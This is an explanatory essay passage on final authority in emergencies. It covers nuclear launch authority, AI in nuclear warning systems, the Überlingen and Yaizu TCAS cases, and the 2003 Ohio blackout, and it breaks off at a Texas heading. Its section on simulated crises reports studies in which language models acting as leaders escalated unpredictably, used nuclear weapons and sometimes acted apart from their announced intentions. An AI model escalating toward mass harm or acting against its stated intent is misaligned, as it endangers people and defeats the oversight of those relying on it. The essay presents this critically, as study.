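Speed is the usual argument for leaving the decision to one person. The NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* explains that fear of a sudden Soviet attack shaped procedures that favour quick action by a single decision-maker. A president who had to assemble a committee might lose the chance to respond. Supporters also value civilian control, because the arrangement keeps generals and crews from starting a nuclear war by themselves. Their third argument is that an enemy is less likely to attack if it expects the armed forces to retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order. If a second person could veto that order, the enemy might hope to avoid retaliation.

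Critics answer that the same arrangement lets one person start a nuclear war. A president may be misinformed, ill or reckless, and the procedures speed up a bad decision as much as a good one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, reformers used to worry mainly about launches without the president's permission but now concentrate on preventing an unwise first strike. The case for speed is much weaker for a first strike, because no missiles are on their way and the president usually has hours or days to consult someone.

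Bills introduced in 2016 and 2017, which the Congressional Research Service analysed, would have barred a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one. Opponents reply that Congress may not be able to limit a commander-in-chief in this way, and that a public debate would forfeit surprise and give the enemy reason to strike first. They also point to cases between a first strike and retaliation, such as when an enemy is visibly fuelling its missiles. These objections are serious for a full vote in Congress, but much weaker for private consultation with a few people.

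Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University have proposed a private check of that kind, in which the defense secretary would certify that an order was authentic and the attorney general that it was legal. Critics reply that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, and that either might be out of reach in a crisis. Some also object to giving an unelected official a veto over an elected president. But a president who had to replace an attorney general before launching a first strike would at least lose some time and alert other people. The rule could lapse once nuclear weapons had exploded on American territory, which would remove most of the worry about speed.

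Other reformers would leave the president's authority alone but end launch on warning. Blair wanted the land-based missiles taken off high alert so that nobody could fire them within minutes of a false alarm. Opponents fear that an enemy would find 400 missiles in known silos a more tempting target, and that putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, also disputes that false alarms ever brought the country close to war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 came nowhere near it, but they were judging two peacetime incidents. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the same alarm might have had a much worse outcome during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

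Requiring a second person's consent is the better safeguard against a first strike, when there is time to obtain it. It would do little to prevent a launch on a false alarm, since the second person would hear the same warning from the same officers and have the same few minutes to decide. Waiting for more evidence is the better safeguard against a false alarm, and the submarines make it possible to wait.

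### AI that advises and AI that could launch

Governments have focused on keeping AI out of the decision to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, but it was a political commitment. The published accounts did not define human control or describe any way to verify it.

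In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had introduced a stricter bill in 2023. It would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law as a separate act.

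The United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control a year later. More than 110 countries voted for the second resolution, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. Neither resolution binds governments.

The nearest known approach to an automatic launch is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons had exploded, a few officers in a deep bunker had permission to launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Like the rules for isolated missile batteries, Perimeter set out what to do when communication failed. The launch decision still involved people, but according to the National Security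 Archive, the system may have minimised human safeguards.

An AI that only warns or advises would leave the president's authority formally intact, but all three false alarms began in the warning system. Podvig makes this point using the June 1980 alarm, when officers had direct data from satellites and radars but still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment and the people at NORAD had not known how the AI reached it. He writes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

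People did end each of these alarms, so that goes a little too far. They could do so because they had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part or, in Petrov's case, a reason to doubt the machine. A useful rule for AI in warning systems would therefore protect access to independent evidence. If software combines satellite and radar data into a single judgement, officers should still receive both sets of data separately, on equipment that the software cannot alter. With that safeguard, AI might help. A program that compared the displays on 3 June could have shown within seconds, without any authority to act, that the command posts' displays showed different attacks.

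### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of how language models behave as national leaders, published in 2024 as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training, so its behavior is weak evidence of how the versions available to ordinary users would act.

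In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or give in to its opponent's demands, although some reduced the level of violence.

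These numbers do not estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample, the crises were invented, and the list of actions made nuclear use easy to choose. Neither experiment had people play the same games, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The models also had only the information provided in the game, and nobody tested whether they could recognise a false alarm. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

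Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it knew that a deadline was coming. A test of restraint without a deadline would have missed this. Of Payne's results, this is the most relevant to a warning system, because an adviser in a nuclear alert would always be working against a deadline.

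## Air traffic: the Überlingen collision and the priority of the onboard system

In each of the nuclear false alarms, people stopped a machine's warning from going any further, but airlines train their pilots to do nearly the opposite and follow the onboard collision avoidance system. If the system signals a climb, they must climb, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. International rules did not make this clear until after 1 July 2002, when two aircraft under the direction of a Swiss controller collided near the German town of Überlingen. One crew had followed the controller while the other followed the onboard system, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

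### How TCAS works

Controllers keep aircraft apart by planning minutes ahead. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is there for when that planning fails. It is a computer with its own transmitter and antennas, and it needs no equipment on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and measures how long each reply takes, which gives the distance. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the other aircraft's altitude. From a series of replies the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and every second it recalculates how long they have left:

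time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

According to the German accident bureau's report on the collision (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), TCAS calls out "traffic, traffic" above 20,000 feet when the time to closest approach drops below 48 seconds. The call tells pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. Below 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also going to pass too close in height, TCAS gives an order known as a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When the orders came over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. At that speed they would cover the distance in 36 seconds, and they collided 36 seconds later.

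The computer chooses a direction by calculating how far apart vertically a climb or a descent would put the aircraft. It aims for a minimum of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If both moves would achieve that, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, according to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

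The pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will start within five seconds. It usually orders a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, and raises that to 2,500 if the aircraft are not separating quickly enough.

### One controller at two desks

Zurich's control centre was responsible for the airspace above Überlingen, although the town is in Germany. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles.

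Two controllers were on the night shift, but at about 23:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Managers had known about this unofficial practice for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller had all of Zurich's airspace on one screen. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen on another radio frequency, and had to roll his chair to the next desk to speak to its crew. Pilots on the two frequencies could not hear each other, so they sometimes called him at the same moment.

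Technicians were also changing the centre's computers that night, which cut the link between the main radar computer and the controllers' screens. This disabled the visual conflict alert, though an audible one still worked. A memorandum had warned that controllers would be working in "fallback mode" but did not say that they would lose the visual alert. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines, and the backup telephone system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus but could not get through. A systems manager in the same room could have suggested an alternative, but the controller thought the manager's shift had ended.

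The visual alert normally appeared two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. That night, it would have appeared at about 23:33. The BFU calculated that the controller had to order an ordinary descent by 23:33:49 to keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft. With a working alert, he would have had nearly 50 seconds to notice and act.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, did have a working alert. It went off at 23:33:24, and from 23:33:36 they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach, before acting outside their own airspace. The rule is sensible for orders, because a second controller telling pilots to turn or descend could make matters worse, but it is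 much harder to justify for a warning that another aircraft is at the same height. Investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening on the emergency frequency, so a broadcast might not have helped.

### The last 50 seconds

The times below are local, two hours ahead of those in the BFU's account.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | TCAS calls out "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
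| 23:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 23:34:56 | As he finishes, TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 23:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 23:35:00 | The computer in Zurich issues its audible conflict alert, but nobody hears it |
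| 23:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's captain acknowledges it |
| 23:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 23:35:19 | The Boeing's pilots report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 23:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and Zurich's radar picture shows the Boeing's descent for the first time |
| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

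The controller did not know that TCAS had given any orders. The equipment could in principle send them to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. When he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing was already about 400 feet lower. He also told them to look to their right, but the Boeing was on their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus, which had just called. The Boeing's pilots took 23 seconds to report their descent because the channel was busy, and by then the controller was working on the other frequency.

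The Tupolev crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for well over a minute and expected to have to avoid it. The controller's order to descend came seven seconds after the "traffic" call and fitted what they expected. By the time TCAS issued its order to climb, the pilot was already pushing the nose down. Only the copilot, who had no official role on that flight, spoke up for the TCAS order, and the discussion ended when the controller repeated his instruction.

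The crew's manual did not make clear whether to follow TCAS or the controller. It described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the responses to TCAS as recommendations, yet it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. International guidance was also inconsistent. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told pilots to avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS order, while another let them use their "best judgement and full authority". A 1998 European training leaflet correctly told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but only in a note.

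### Why both crews must obey the same source

The controller's order alone, or the pair of TCAS orders alone, would probably have kept the aircraft apart. When they collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's cruising height, so the Boeing would have passed above it if it had stayed level, as the controller expected. The table compares the four combinations of moves. The Tupolev's descent comes from the recorded data. Except in the actual collision, the other moves are calculated for a response after five seconds at 1,500 feet a minute.

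| Height between the aircraft | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends | about 1,100 feet | none |
| Tupolev climbs | about 700 feet | about 1,400 feet |

These figures are rough, but EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed in simulations that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. Based on the table, it also seems that a priority rule would have helped even if it had favoured the controller, as long as both crews followed it.

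There are still good reasons to prefer TCAS. Its information was fresher than the controller's, and its orders reached both cockpits at once. A controller has to call one aircraft at a time, and this one took nearly eight seconds to give a single instruction. The controller's advantage is that he can see the wider traffic, including aircraft that TCAS is not tracking. That matters when there are several minutes to act, but with 36 seconds left, the nearest aircraft is usually a more urgent danger than anything else on his screen.

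### The near-collision off Japan

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people received the same kind of contradictory orders. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 was climbing away from Tokyo towards a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller and his supervisor had forgotten about the DC-10. Their conflict alert should have come three minutes before the aircraft got too close, but it came about two and a half minutes late because the software did not allow for the 747's turn.

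The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the flight numbers and gave the order to the 747. TCAS then told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10 followed TCAS, but the 747's captain kept descending. The supervisor ordered "JAL957", a flight that did not exist, to descend, then told the 747 to climb but got no reply. At the last moment the 747 dived and the DC-10 pulled up.

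The two aircraft missed each other by about 130 feet, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin. The 747's captain estimated 10 metres (about 33 feet). The 747's dive injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling.

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission recorded the captain's reasons for ignoring TCAS. He assumed the controller had complete information about the traffic, and he could see the DC-10. He had already reduced power to descend and feared the aircraft might stall if he pulled it into a climb. His reasons were understandable, but he was wrong about the most important ones. The controllers had less information than he supposed, and investigators found that the 747 would have reached 37,800 feet if he had followed TCAS. They also concluded that pilots at high speed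 and altitude can hardly judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it is very close.

In its interim proposals of June 2001, the commission asked only for a survey of past cases and a study of possible improvements on the question of obeying TCAS. In its final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, it called for pilots to follow TCAS when TCAS instructions conflict with the controller's, with few exceptions, and asked ICAO to make this duty explicit. Fullbrook (2002) noted the strong parallels between the two cases at the time.

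### What the rule requires

ICAO then amended its rules so that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would clearly endanger the aircraft. The ACAS II Bulletin stresses that seeing the other aircraft does not justify disregarding an order, and that pilots must never manoeuvre opposite to it. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, any crew that does not respond to an order is responsible for safe separation.

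Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path, though he may still tell the crew about other traffic. He is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. He resumes responsibility when the crew report that they have returned to their clearance, or when they report that they are returning to it and acknowledge a new one.

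This part of the rule already existed in 2002, but it could not help a controller who had heard no report. Because a controller may keep giving orders for some seconds after TCAS has taken over, the pilots' duty to disregard those orders is the more important half of the rule. After the 2001 incident, Japan's aviation authorities planned to show TCAS orders on controllers' radar screens, which would shorten the time when both are giving orders without adding a task for busy pilots.

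Engineers also worked on what TCAS should do when one crew disobeys it. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an order, but only under conditions too restrictive to help in this collision. EUROCONTROL found in simulations that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the Boeing's order and produced enough separation if its pilots had responded. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (2018) helped test a revised version of the change proposed in 2004. According to the FAA, the later TCAS version 7.1 handles reversals better when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. That version is now compulsory in Europe and elsewhere.

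### A narrow last word

TCAS has final authority only over avoiding a collision with a nearby aircraft. It can order a crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but not to turn or take a new route. At cruising altitude, its orders usually begin about 35 seconds before the closest approach and end with the announcement "clear of conflict". Pilots should leave the height assigned by the controller only as far as the order requires, and return to it after that announcement. On the Tupolev, warnings of an imminent collision with the ground took priority over TCAS even while a TCAS order was active.

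The rule requires pilots to react quickly and trust the system, much as the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to do. But a missile crew cannot take back a shot at a friendly aircraft, whereas a needless TCAS order normally changes an aircraft's height by a few hundred feet, which the crew can correct within a minute or so. The designers can therefore accept many unnecessary orders in order to catch the rare real one. The FAA points out that an order does not necessarily mean a near-collision, or even that the aircraft have broken the separation rules.

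Overruling the computer is also more dangerous for a pilot than for a Patriot operator. An operator who doubts the computer can sometimes gain information by waiting, as the track may change, whereas a pilot who overrules TCAS is moving towards another aircraft whose crew may be relying on the opposite manoeuvre. This is a strong argument for giving pilots very little discretion, but it applies only because the two aircraft's computers have coordinated their orders. It would not justify the same obedience to a system that advised one crew without information about what the other would do.

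### Near the ground

TCAS depends on other aircraft having a working transponder that reports altitude. It cannot detect a glider without one, and an incorrect altitude can lead to an incorrect instruction. TCAS also predicts paths as straight lines, so its calculation can be wrong when an aircraft turns. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, and the rules described by the BFU allowed an aircraft to keep flying for up to ten days after the unit failed.

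The most important limit on TCAS is height. Close to the ground, an order to descend could itself cause a crash, and pilots who are landing have little room for abrupt manoeuvres. The Tupolev's manual listed the stages in which the system stops issuing orders as the aircraft gets lower.

| Height above ground | What TCAS no longer does |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Order a faster descent |
| Below 900 feet descending, or 1,100 feet climbing | Order any climb or descent |
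| Below 400 feet descending, or 600 feet climbing | Give spoken warnings |

An aircraft on final approach therefore receives no TCAS order to climb or descend. On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was coming in to land, and at that distance an airliner on a normal approach is only a few hundred feet up. TCAS could at most have alerted the pilots to the helicopter, without directing them how to avoid it.

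Separation then depended on the controller and on the crews seeing each other. The tower had combined two positions, so one controller was handling helicopters as well as arriving and departing airliners at the point where the automatic protection was weakest. FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the factors discussed at the final hearing of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) included controller workload and errors in the Black Hawk's altimeters. Such errors matter a great deal when a helicopter is supposed to pass beneath a descending jet.

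NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticised the FAA and the Army for their airspace design, safety oversight and management of risk, so the Potomac collision cannot be blamed on the controller or the combined positions alone. According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable*, the probable cause centred on a helicopter route that ran close to a runway's approach path, without procedures to offset the risk. A second controller might have noticed the conflict sooner, but would have been managing the same route with the same small margin for error.

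FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that ADS-B In, which lets a crew see the positions that other aircraft broadcast, topped the NTSB's list of 48 new recommendations. It would give pilots traffic information even when a controller has no time to speak to them. But it works only if the other aircraft is broadcasting, and a traffic display does not determine which aircraft should move. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had the Boeing on their screen long before the TCAS instruction, and they spent much of that time trying to work out where it was.

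Changing the route or its procedures would leave everyone with less to do in the final seconds. If helicopters had to wait outside the approach path whenever a jet was landing on that runway, their crews would lose some time, but neither they nor the controller would have to judge a gap of a few hundred feet in the dark.

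## Cutting off customers to save a grid: Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

Grid operators can deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. This leaves people without electricity, whereas a needless TCAS order does little harm. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had the authority to shed load but did not use it, and a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. On 15 February 2021, operators in Texas shed load with less than five minutes to spare, but their orders also cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations.

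### Why supply has to match demand

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power stations have to produce it almost at the moment customers use it. North American generators turn in step and produce a current that alternates at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 times a second. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, which any control room can measure directly. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) compares frequency to a patient's pulse. The report comes from a joint investigation of the Texas emergency by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

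Running at a low frequency can damage turbine blades, so relays disconnect a generator if the frequency stays low for too long. That protects the machine but worsens the power shortage, so the frequency drops further.

Several defences come before load shedding. Generators with spare capacity raise their output automatically within seconds. A central computer adjusts others, and operators can start more power stations or call on large customers who have agreed to switch off when asked. If these measures run out, operators disconnect customers who have not agreed to it. If the frequency falls too fast for operators to respond, relays cut off blocks of customers automatically. In Texas, the relays disconnect the first block, 5% of demand, at 59.3 Hz.

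Whether a failure happens too fast for operators to respond depends on the state of the grid. During the Texas emergency, the loss of one 133-megawatt (MW) generator lowered the frequency by about 2.6 thousandths of a hertz per second for every 100 MW lost. At that rate, losing 1,000 MW at once would take the frequency from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz in about 27 seconds. Only a relay can respond in that time. When generators fail one after another over an hour, operators have minutes to respond and can choose how much load to cut.

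Overloaded lines are a separate danger and may not affect the frequency at all. Current divides among all the available paths, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. When one line fails, its load shifts at once to the others, which heat up and sag. Operators therefore run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. Under the rules in force in 2003, they had 30 minutes after each loss to restore that margin.

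Someone has to be able to order load shedding without asking permission, because there is little time and nobody wants to volunteer. Each company on the grid benefits if a neighbour cuts off customers instead. The person who gives the order also takes a personal risk, because customers who lose power may blame them without seeing the blackout the order prevented. After the 2003 blackout, investigators recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

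### FirstEnergy loses its alarms

FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, ran the grid around that city and Cleveland. Its reliability coordinator was MISO, the Midwest grid operator. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), came under a different coordinator, PJM. The day was warm, demand was moderately high, and a large generator on Lake Erie had shut down at 13:31, so Cleveland needed more power from elsewhere.

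| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, and computer staff begin repairs |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and fails for good |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that the screens are not updating |
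| 15:48 | PJM is aware of a possible overload on the Sammis–Star line |
| 15:56 | PJM warns FirstEnergy about Sammis–Star |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star fails, and the blackout begins to spread |

The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and Harding–Chamberlin was at only 44% of its limit. NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, describes the chance of three such failures occurring at random within about half an hour as extremely small. A grid that can survive any single failure is much less safe when several failures share a cause.

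The alarm software stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and checked that its programs were running, but not that alarms were coming through. They did not tell the operators about the server failures, and NERC found that they had no formal procedure for doing so. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have appeared in the hour and a half after 14:14, but the operators did not notice that there were none.

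The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data, so the right information was available, as it had been on the cruiser Vincennes. An operator could have found a failed line by opening the right display, although at times a screen took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Many other control rooms had a wall map showing the state of every major line, but FirstEnergy's did not.

The operators could also have learned of the trouble by telephone. At 14:32 AEP called about the Star–South Canton line, which had briefly disconnected and reconnected after touching the tree earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, after its own equipment had confirmed the event, and the operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. AEP then began to wonder whether its own reading was a fluke.

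His answer was reasonable if the alarms were working. If a neighbour's report of a failed line is right nine times in ten, and a working alarm system misses one failure in 100, an operator who gets the call but no alarm should put the chance of a real failure at only 8%. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that the alarms are not working, the figure rises to 65%. He had some reason to doubt the alarms because FirstEnergy's had failed before, and the second call gave him more reason.

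From about 15:35, power stations and other control centres reported voltage spikes and tripped equipment. The operators began to suspect a serious problem but thought it was on someone else's grid. They seldom shared what they heard, and one of them worked across the hall from the rest. At around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. FirstEnergy still did not declare an emergency or cut off any customers.

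### Why MISO's state estimator failed

A state estimator uses measurements and a model of how the grid's lines connect to find voltages and flows that fit both. If the model shows a line in service when it is out, the measured flows will not fit, and the software either finds no solution or gives one with a large error. A second program needs the solution to test what would happen if each line or generator failed next, so it cannot run without one.

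MISO's estimator first went wrong at about 12:15, because nobody had linked the status of a failed line in Indiana to the model. An analyst corrected the line's status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. But he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. By then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had also failed, and its status was not linked to the model either. A MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The staff called PJM to check at about 15:30, and the estimator worked again at 15:41, the same minute the Star–South Canton line failed. It was back in full automatic operation about two minutes before the Sammis–Star line went down.

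The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it left one wrong entry in MISO's model. That error deprived MISO of its estimate for the whole region, including the area where the emergency was developing.

MISO had other ways to find out. FirstEnergy's computers were still sending it accurate data, and when Harding–Chamberlin failed, MISO received a signal that switches had opened. Its screens did not link the switches to the line, and its staff learned of the loss only that evening. MISO also had a program that monitored selected groups of lines, but it took its list of failed lines from a shared database that companies did not have to update in real time. NERC calculated that, with correct data, the program would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line, 22 minutes before Hanna–Juniper went out of service.

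NERC concluded that MISO had delegated much of its oversight to the companies it was supposed to watch, and had not provided "a redundant set of eyes" with an adequate view of the whole area. NERC treated this as a broader weakness, but listed MISO's missing data as one of the direct causes, meaning that the blackout might not have happened if MISO had had the data. This is harder to establish than the same claim about the trees or the alarms, because FirstEnergy's operators had already dismissed two calls from AEP and might have dismissed a warning from MISO too. MISO could then have ordered load shedding itself, as NERC's policies allowed coordinators to do, but companies and coordinators disagreed about how far that authority extended.

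### What PJM noticed at 15:48

PJM's staff knew more about the danger than the people who could most easily have dealt with it. At 15:35 AEP had asked PJM to relieve the Star–South Canton line by cutting back sales of power across the region, which normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. This was the wrong remedy, because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers. The line failed while AEP and PJM were still discussing the request.

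At 15:48 PJM called MISO to report the loss of Star–South Canton. The two coordinators' figures for the flow on Sammis–Star differed, so they wondered whether Star–South Canton had come back into service. NERC found that they had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one saw in the other's area. At 15:56 PJM told FirstEnergy directly that Sammis–Star was over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload, and one of its operators thought that AEP must have lost something major.

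FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of the power flowing through it, while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076. If the flow had been 1,200, which is 92% of FirstEnergy's limit and 112% of the others', two operators could have read the same meter correctly and disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

Kormos, speaking for PJM, said that "things were happening too rapidly to even have conversations" and that PJM could have taken no immediate action, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Blackout warnings came too late, power grid operator says*. The first claim is unconvincing for the 18 minutes after 15:48, because PJM spoke to both MISO and FirstEnergy in that time. The second is stronger, because PJM's staff could keep warning, but the customers who needed to be cut off were FirstEnergy's. They were watching a danger in someone else's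 area, like the Karlsruhe controllers who saw two aircraft converging over Überlingen.

### The 1,500 megawatts nobody cut

Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand, would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes Allison Silverstein, an adviser to FERC's chairman, as saying the blackout would then have been "a local Ohio problem". Instead, a relay responded to the overload as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line, and within minutes the failures spread beyond anyone's control. The blackout cut off an estimated 50 million customers, some for up to four days, and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, Channel Insider reported.

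The order would have been worthwhile even if a blackout had seemed unlikely. Cutting 1,500 MW for two hours would have deprived customers of 3,000 megawatt-hours, which would have cost them $30 million at a fairly high assumed value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour. With a blackout costing $4 billion, the cut would have been justified if it lowered the chance of one by more than 0.75 percentage points. An operator who followed this arithmetic strictly would shed load many times for every blackout he prevented, and customers and regulators might not tolerate that. Still, the arithmetic suggests that waiting for certainty was much too cautious.

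It is less clear that FirstEnergy could have carried out the order in time. The investigators thought that by 15:46 it might already have been too late, and the amount of load to be cut grew as smaller lines failed. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely. Its plan relied on sending people out to operate switches, which suits a shortage foreseen hours ahead. An operator with formal final authority who had understood everything at 15:46 would have had 20 minutes to cut 1,500 MW, largely by hand, and might not have managed it.

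### Rules that companies have to follow

In 2003 the grid ran on voluntary guidelines, and the investigators' first recommendation was to make them mandatory. NERC now writes standards that take effect once FERC approves them, and companies that break them can face penalties. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-0* (2005) required companies to obey a reliability coordinator in most circumstances. A company that could not comply had to tell the coordinator immediately so that it could try something else. The later IRO-001-4, set out in NERC's *Reliability Coordination*, puts the duty on the coordinator, who "shall act", either directly or by instructing others, so a coordinator who sees an emergency and only reports it would now have to explain why.

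NERC also cited the 2003 blackout when it proposed a clearer division of responsibilities, in which the coordinator would handle the limits whose violation could black out a wide area and the company running the lines would handle the rest. This would have established in advance which of them was responsible for the Sammis–Star line, provided both knew which kind of limit applied to it.

Other standards address the silent alarms. NERC requires each coordinator to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, and NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* extends this requirement to the companies that run lines and balance supply with demand. A monitor inside the same program could stall too, so NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) advises a design in which a stalled alarm processor cannot disable the monitor. One option is a "heartbeat", a regular signal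 whose absence raises the alert. According to FERC (2020), the standards also aim to show operators how good their information is. That would help when a state estimator has stopped running.

These measures are cheap and would probably have warned FirstEnergy most of an hour earlier. But the underlying problem persisted after standards became mandatory. In 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona set off a blackout in the Southwest. According to the Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning*, FERC and NERC found that operators there again lacked an adequate picture of the grid. They could have prevented the cascade by acting on their own software's warnings, for instance by shedding load, the agencies found.

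Coordinators who use the authority quickly draw the opposite complaint. After an outage in Louisiana in May 2025, reviews recommended improving how MISO, the utility and regulators handle such emergencies. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* notes that the emergency limit MISO had declared left them very little time to communicate. The complaint is fair, but the remedy is to consult before an emergency about who will lose power and how they will be told, because a coordinator who has to consult during one may end up in the same position as PJM in 2003.

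### Texas, 15 February 2021

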